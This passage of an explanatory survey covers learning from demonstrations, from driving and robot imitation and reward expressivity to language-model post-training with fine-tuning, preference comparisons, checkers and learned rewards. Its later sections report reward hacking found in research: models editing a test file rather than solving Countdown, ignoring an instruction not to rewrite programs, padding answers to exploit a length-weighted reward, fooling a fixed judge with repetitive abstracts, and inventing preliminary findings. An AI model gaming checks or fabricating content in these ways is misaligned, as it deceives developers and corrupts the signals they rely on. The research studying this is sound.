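When the goal is to match a recorded trajectory, an exact copy gets the best possible score, so nothing can score higher than the demonstrator. Cloned policies have much the same limit. This matters in driving because people don't always drive well. For *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged about 33,600 two-second pieces of human driving and found 15 per cent unreasonable. The share in ordinary driving should be lower, because the researchers had picked out driving that scored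 poorly on fixed rules. Using fixed rules instead of recordings has its own problem, since the rules had also penalised the other 85 per cent, which people found reasonable, such as leaving a lane briefly to get round an obstacle.

A plan can also be close to the human path and still fail. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) examined a planner's runs in a simulator. Plans from runs with a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres in completed runs. The two groups of runs involved different situations, so this doesn't show that staying close causes collisions.

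In their next experiment, they smoothed each plan while keeping its end point fixed, because many plans demanded impossible acceleration or turning. Judged by distance from the human path, smoothing made the plans of one planner, UniAD, worse, moving them an average of 3 centimetres further away, but it raised the driving score from 27.8 to 37.3.

Combining several recordings can produce a better path than any one of them, as it did for the helicopter, but only if their errors differ. If every driver cuts the same corner, the combined path will cut it too.

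### The learner may have a different body

Someone carrying a tray might push a door open with their hip, which a robot on wheels doesn't have, so a designer who wants the robot to copy the trajectory first has to decide what counts as the same motion. Viewpoint raises a similar problem, because a camera on the demonstrator's head and one on the robot's chest produce different images of the same movement.

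The designer can avoid this problem by recording the objects instead of the body, since the tray's path and the door's angle can be the same for the demonstrator and the robot. But if a child is standing behind the door, the position of the robot's body matters again, and a recording of the tray doesn't include it. So the designer still has to decide what matters in the task when choosing what to record.

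### Some tasks have no demonstrator

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) note that demonstrations are infeasible for some tasks, such as steering a swarm of robots, and that other tasks take more skill or more recordings than people can provide. In their system, the user draws traffic rules for a factory robot on a map. The system then shows pairs of routes, some of which break a rule to save time, and the user picks the better one. After at most 20 choices, the robot's performance had improved by an average of 14 per cent.

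Without a demonstrator, there is no trajectory to record, but a planner can still compute one. Someone then has to decide whether it is good. In the factory, the path was only a proposal, and the users' choices supplied the standard for judging it.

### Goals that an ordinary reward cannot express

Rewards have limits too. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, action and next state. They proved that there are sets of acceptable policies, and orderings of trajectories, that no such reward can express.

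Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state. As an illustration, suppose a guard walks from a gate to a shed and back, and can take the north or the south path each way. The task is to come back by a different path. If the discount factor is γ, the returns are:

| Walk | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| North, then south | out(N) + γ back(S) | Yes |
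| South, then north | out(S) + γ back(N) | Yes |
| North, then north | out(N) + γ back(N) | No |
| South, then south | out(S) + γ back(S) | No |

North–south beats north–north only if back(S) is larger than back(N), and south–north beats south–south only if back(N) is larger than back(S). No reward can satisfy both. The same argument applies if the guard repeats the walk forever.

Matching the expert's occupancy measure doesn't help either, because a guard who splits their time evenly between the two acceptable walks has the same occupancy measure as one who splits it evenly between the two unacceptable walks. Both guards take each path on half the trips out and half the trips back.

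Including the outward path in the state fixes this, because a reward of 1 for coming back by the other path then works. The theorem is therefore about what a reward can express with a *given* description of the state. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that rewards based on the whole history quickly become hard to learn. The guard needs to remember only one fact, but a designer who doesn't know which facts matter might have to record the whole history. After 20 choices between two paths, there are more than a million possible histories.

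Another of their counterexamples is less convincing. It requires one policy to be better than another when the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies to these examples by defining preferences over the outcomes that policies produce. By that definition the two policies are equally good, so there is no preference for a reward to express. The guard's four walks have different outcomes, so this reply doesn't apply to them.

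Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and that share fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people want done, so this doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

Another of their theorems is relevant to Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the most transferable definition of a task. It shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. To choose a reward, the designer then has to know which environment the agent will be in, even though the task is the same.

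Other formal languages can express some of these goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the guard, one reward could count uses of the north path and another could count uses of the south path, with a minimum required for each. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that ordinary rewards and linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always avoid lava" and "eventually reach the charger", can each express some orderings of policies that the other cannot.

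A single recording is still no better as a goal. Suppose the recorded walk is north–south, and the distance counts the legs on which another walk differs. The two unacceptable walks differ on one leg each, while south–north, the other acceptable walk, differs on both and so ranks last. The guard needs a condition on the whole trajectory.

### Inferring conditions from demonstrations

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) infers such conditions. A condition φ is a set of trajectories, and each trajectory either satisfies it or doesn't. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid has to reach a charger without touching lava. If it gets wet, it also has to visit a drying tile before it charges. Whether a robot at the charger has succeeded therefore depends on the path it took.

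The method compares the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. If the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability q and the random agent does so with probability r, then

P(trajectory | φ) = P(trajectory under random actions) × q/r if it satisfies φ

P(trajectory | φ) = P(trajectory under random actions) × (1 − q)/(1 − r) if it doesn't

A condition gets the most support when the demonstrator usually meets it and a random agent seldom would. Suppose random movement avoids lava 40 per cent of the time, but avoids lava and reaches a charger only 5 per cent of the time. If the demonstrator always does both, each recording is 2.5 times as probable under the first condition as under random movement, and 20 times as probable under the second. After three recordings, the second condition is 512 times as well supported as the first.

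Under the formula, a condition and its opposite fit equally well, since a demonstrator who always avoids lava also always fails at touching it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out the opposite by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, the same kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found IRL needs. The formula also favours conditions that are too narrow. A random agent would almost never follow one of the three recorded paths exactly, so requiring that would beat both of the sensible conditions if it were a candidate. The learner therefore needs a well-chosen list of candidates or a preference for simple conditions.

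A later method, from *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), prefers simple ones. It represents each condition as a small automaton, a machine that reads the path step by step, remembers a few facts and finally accepts or rejects it. The search works like this:

1. Pick a simple automaton that agrees with the examples labelled so far. At the start there are none.
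2. Use a planner to work out how surprising the demonstration would be if that automaton were the task.
3. Find another path whose label, if changed from success to failure or the reverse, would make the demonstration less surprising.
4. Add that path to the examples with its new label, and repeat.

In one demonstration, wind pushes the robot into water, and the robot then takes a detour to a drying tile. The detour makes sense if going straight from the water to the charger counts as a failure, but not if the task is only to avoid lava and reach a charger. If the robot had stayed dry, it would have had no reason to visit the drying tile, and the demonstration would not have revealed this rule. The method needs only one or two demonstrations to find such a rule, though in this example it is given the lava and charger requirements in advance.

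A condition can also remain correct after changes to the environment that make a learned reward fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for reaching a charger without touching lava. The reward worked on the original grid, but when they removed one charger, the path with the highest reward went through lava.

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a charger and −1 for touching lava, with a discount factor of 0.69. A charger three steps away by a safe route is worth 3.3. A second charger is four steps away through lava, which the robot touches after two steps, or eight steps away by a safe route. The lava route is worth 1.8 and the safe one 0.5. The robot therefore goes to the first charger and avoids lava, but if that charger is removed, it walks through lava to reach the second. The condition "reach a charger and never touch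 lava" would rule out that path, however long the safe route was.

The drawback of a yes-or-no condition is that all failures count the same. A robot that stops one step short of the charger does no better than one that drives into the lava. Such a condition also can't directly express that something should happen as fast as possible.

### Which obstacles are permanent

Some of the obstacles follow from definitions, so more data or better models won't remove them. Trajectories can't be ranked against a goal trajectory without a distance or some other rule. If the rule is a distance, an exact copy of the goal always ranks highest. And when events depend on chance, no policy can guarantee that they will repeat.

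The other obstacles seem to matter less when the learner already knows more, though this is an inference and not a published result. A robot that knew enough about kitchens and bodies could work out what a recorded path implies for a new starting point or a shorter arm. The annotators of driving plans did something similar when they used one human path to judge very different ones. When no person can demonstrate a task, a planner can sometimes produce the trajectory instead.

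The rest looks like habit. The mathematics doesn't require researchers to score a car against a single path, or to treat a metre's deviation towards the cyclist the same as a metre's deviation away. Waymo's rated paths already avoid scoring against a single path. Making rewards ignore history is also a convention, and Abel and colleagues adopted it partly because it is standard in reinforcement learning. A designer who wants the guard to come back by a different path can add one fact to the state, or write a condition on the whole walk.

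## Demonstrations in the training of language models

Learning from demonstrations is easier for a language model than for a robot. The demonstrator and the learner both produce text, so nobody has to convert a movement to fit another body, and a failed attempt uses only some computing time. Demonstrations are also plentiful. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) mentions the highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Getting a reward is the main difficulty, as it is with robots.

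### Writing as a decision process

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a language model's writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, including the user's question. An action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics add the token to the end of the text. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". The process stops when the model picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

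The dynamics are therefore known exactly and never change, which removes one problem that robots have with learned rewards. In the house with the two buttons, the shaped reward failed only after somebody rewired the buttons. No similar change can happen with text, because a new word always goes after the last one. A learned reward for text still has to work for new questions and for answers unlike any it was fitted to.

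The discount factor determines how much an answer's length matters. If it is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300. The model description contains no reward, so developers have to get one from data.

### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

The simplest approach does without a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions x with good answers y and trains the model to predict each token of the answer from everything before it. The loss for one example is

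−Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) points out that this is behavioural cloning with the log loss. It also shows that this amounts to matching the demonstrator's probabilities for whole answers, using the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance. This divergence is very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator wrote, but it penalises the model less for giving probability to things the demonstrator would never write.

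Suppose experts give each of two good answers half the time, and a mixture of the two is worthless. A small model can either write each good answer 30 per cent of the time and the mixture 40 per cent, or write the first answer 98 per cent of the time and the second answer and the mixture 1 per cent each. The average loss on the experts' answers is 1.20 for the first model and 2.31 for the second. Fine-tuning minimises this loss, so it selects the first model, even though 40 per cent of that model's answers are worthless.

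Some of the earlier objections to cloning also apply to language models. A model that has written a bad sentence has to continue from it, although its training examples contain only good sentences. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on popular Reddit stories and found that its own stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. It won fewer comparisons with human stories than before the fine-tuning. The proof that small errors can grow exponentially doesn't apply here, because it concerns continuous actions and tokens are discrete. Foster and colleagues' more favourable bound for the log loss is closer to this case, but it assumes that the model can match the expert exactly and that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a small model that learns from many writers.

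The most serious gap is that a finished answer doesn't show how the writer arrived at it. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, fine-tuned a model on the products of four-digit numbers. It got 0.5 per cent of new products right. A model that learned by reinforcement learning to work through the multiplication before answering got 94 per cent. Developers can add written reasoning to the examples, but someone has to produce it.

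### Comparing answers

Comparisons can train behaviour that nobody is able to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated one-legged robot and asked which clip was better. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

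To turn comparisons into a reward, the developer trains a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score R. The training uses the same formula that ranking methods such as T-REX apply to trajectories. If two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73 per cent of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the same question does not change it.

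Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If β is the size of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

This is the maximum-entropy formula with the starting model's probabilities in place of equal ones. Suppose the starting model gives a poor answer 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent, and the good answer scores 1 point more. With a β of 0.5, the trained model gives the good answer 45 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.1, it does so more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which a developer wants only if the score is right.

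*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on both demonstrations and rankings. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, asked people to rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the fine-tuned model further. People preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Both results compare InstructGPT with a model that had neither kind of training, so they include the benefit of the demonstrations.

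Judging can be easier than demonstrating because the judge doesn't have to find the answer. In the number game Countdown, a player might have to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6. One of Cai and colleagues' models needed 20 attempts to find 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)), but anyone can check it in three steps. A person who couldn't write a good poem may still be able to pick the better of two. People also compare answers that the model itself produced, so their judgments cover its mistakes, as corrections do in DAgger.

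Comparisons don't always have the advantage. Cai and colleagues note that checking a hard mathematical answer often means solving the problem from scratch. Sun and van der Schaar add that comparisons are expensive to keep collecting and are noisy, because both answers usually come from the same model and may be hard to tell apart. Privacy can also be an obstacle, since a hospital may have plenty of its doctors' diagnoses but be unable to send patients' records to outside annotators.

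### Checking answers automatically

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's output, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Training on this signal is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning.

A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. Training then makes the right answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely. If all eight are wrong, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

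A checker rewards success however the model achieves it. Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs in short programs and told it not to rewrite them from scratch. The reward depended only on passing the tests, and the model rewrote the programs anyway. Another task was a version of Countdown in which the model could edit the file containing the test. The model stopped doing arithmetic and changed the test instead.

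Many tasks, such as writing a financial analysis or a literature review, have good examples but no checker. This has revived interest in inferring a reward from the examples.

### Learning a reward from worked solutions

One method, used in GAIL, is to train a classifier to tell the expert's answers from the model's and reward the model for answers that look like the expert's. With text, the classifier can tell them apart by the writer's habits, regardless of the quality of the answers. To address this, Sun and van der Schaar trained the classifier to compare answers from two versions of the same model, one before fine-tuning on the demonstrations and one after. The classifier then learns what fine-tuning changed, and they used its score to pick the best of several answers.

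Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained models on the learned reward. Their method, R-AIRL, works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem for which there is an expert solution with its reasoning.
2. The classifier's good examples are the expert solution and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer.
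3. Its bad examples are the model's other solutions, along with expert solutions into which the researchers have put errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.
4. The classifier learns to separate the two groups. Its score D becomes the reward log D − log(1 − D), and GRPO trains the model on it.
5. The steps repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 put both writers' styles in both groups, so style alone can't separate the groups. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly when the classifier judges each solution only at its end. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MedReason contains questions from medical exams.

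| Test | Model | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
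| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

On arithmetic, the learned reward gives most of the benefit of a checker. Elsewhere, any gains over fine-tuning are under 2 points, which is within the margin of error, and for Llama it does worse than fine-tuning on both tests.

The classifier learned from solutions sorted by whether their final answer agreed with the expert's, which is very close to checking them. When Fanconi and colleagues left out this sorting, a smaller model scored 31 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 56 per cent with it. The arithmetic results therefore depend heavily on a comparison that wouldn't be possible for essays, because two good essays rarely match word for word.

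The classifier can also score every token, which makes it useful for finding mistakes. The researchers inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. The fall came within seven tokens of the error in 55 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model, which is 24 to 48 percentage points above chance. The per-token reward was less reliable as a training signal, and Qwen2.5-7B trained with it scored only 38.4 per cent on GSM8K.

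### A contest between a writer and a critic

Cai and colleagues used only questions and final answers. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees this answer and the expert's without being told which is which, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, and the policy receives 1 if the critic picks wrongly. In the mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6.

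The critic does better to declare a tie when its confidence in its choice is below 55 per cent. A policy as good as the expert therefore gets a steady reward of 0.6, rather than the random 1 or 0 it would get if the critic had to guess.

They tested RARO on Countdown, with GPT-5's solutions as demonstrations; on general mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, with reference answers; and on writing poems to a short description, with published poems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Countdown and DeepMath. For poems, it gives the percentage of comparisons, judged by GPT-5, that the model's poem won against the published poem. The model had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two tasks.

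| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

In Countdown, the model learned to try a combination, check whether the result was too high or too low, and try another, although no demonstration showed this. Its accuracy rose to 61.3 per cent when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, while the fine-tuned model's stayed at 40.7. On DeepMath, training with the checker still gave clearly better results. The poetry result depends on a single judge's taste, and the poetry scores kept fluctuating during training.

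Bou and colleagues made the judge a separate model, which could be much larger than the writer. The judge receives one answer at a time, without the reasoning, and the writer's only reward is the probability the judge gives that the answer is a reference answer. They tested this method, called RAL, on multiplication, the version of Countdown with an editable test, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure.

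| Task | Fine-tuning | RAL, small judge | RAL, large judge | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown with editable test | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

A reward learned from reference answers alone can do as well as a checker, though RAL was trained for more steps. On the first two tasks, the differences between RAL and the checker are within the margin of error. On the third, RAL did better, perhaps because a judge can score one wrong formula higher than another. The checker gives every wrong formula zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all score zero. Plain fine-tuning beat both on this task, which Bou and colleagues suggest depends less on explicit reasoning.

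These results conflict with those of Damani and colleagues, who also tried a reward from a classifier alone. In bug fixing, their model learned to make small changes like a human programmer's but didn't fix more bugs, and in Countdown its accuracy hardly improved. The two teams used different models, and Damani and colleagues' classifier was the same size as the writer. Since RAL improved with larger judges and longer training, the judge's ability may explain the difference, but no experiment has tested this directly.

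### When the model exploits the learned reward

A reward learned from demonstrations can be gamed, just like a hand-written one. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives a clear example because its reward is simple enough to read. The reward depends on eight properties of an answer, including its helpfulness and harmlessness (both scored by another model), its topics and its length. A classifier learns how these properties differ between the model's answers and demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, some for adults and some for children.

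The researchers' initial classifier gave length a positive weight, so a longer answer could earn a higher reward without being any better. When they kept this reward fixed, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier nearly always scored the model's answers as more expert than the expert demonstrations that the reward was supposed to explain.

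Refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers solved this problem. Longer answers no longer scored higher, and the average length stayed near 648 tokens. Another language model compared each version's answers with those of the original model. It preferred the version trained with the refitted classifier 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for the version trained with a fixed classifier and 79.0 per cent for fine-tuning alone.

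Refitting helps only if the classifier can still recognise the policy's earlier strategies. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to cycle through a set of strategies, returning to each one after the critic could no longer recognise it. They therefore kept all past answers and drew half of the critic's training examples from them. Without these stored answers, their smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent.

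A fixed judge is easier to exploit, even if it is a capable model. Bou and colleagues trained a writer model to produce believable abstracts of research papers, rewarding it whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook its abstract for a real one. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge kept learning, the writer model moved to biomedical topics without being told to, and its abstracts stayed varied.

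Demonstrations can also protect a checker from exploitation. Damani and colleagues multiply the two signals:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the classifier's probability that the answer is a demonstration. If an edited test passes but the classifier gives it a D of 0.02, it earns 0.02, while an honest solution with a D of 0.5 earns 0.5. In the Countdown task, a model that they fine-tuned on demonstrations and then trained with the checker alone cheated in more than 96 per cent of its answers, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. With the combined reward it cheated in 1 per cent, although a tenth of the demonstrations themselves contained cheating. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent and the changes stayed about as small as a human programmer's.

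Damani and colleagues describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard way to combine demonstrations with a checker. It is less clear whether a learned reward also needs fine-tuning first. In Wiliński and colleagues' main test, their reward worked much better after fine-tuning (85.8 per cent) than without it (72.1 per cent). On a second set of questions, with demonstrations from another model, it worked slightly better without fine-tuning.

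A judge that the writer can't trick still rewards resemblance to the examples, which may not be what the developer wants. In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field saw each generated abstract next to the real one. They mistook the real one for the machine-written one 55 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The figure was 37 per cent for the best of three leading commercial models. Real applications describe preliminary findings, so the trained model's abstracts did too, but the model had been given no findings and made them up.
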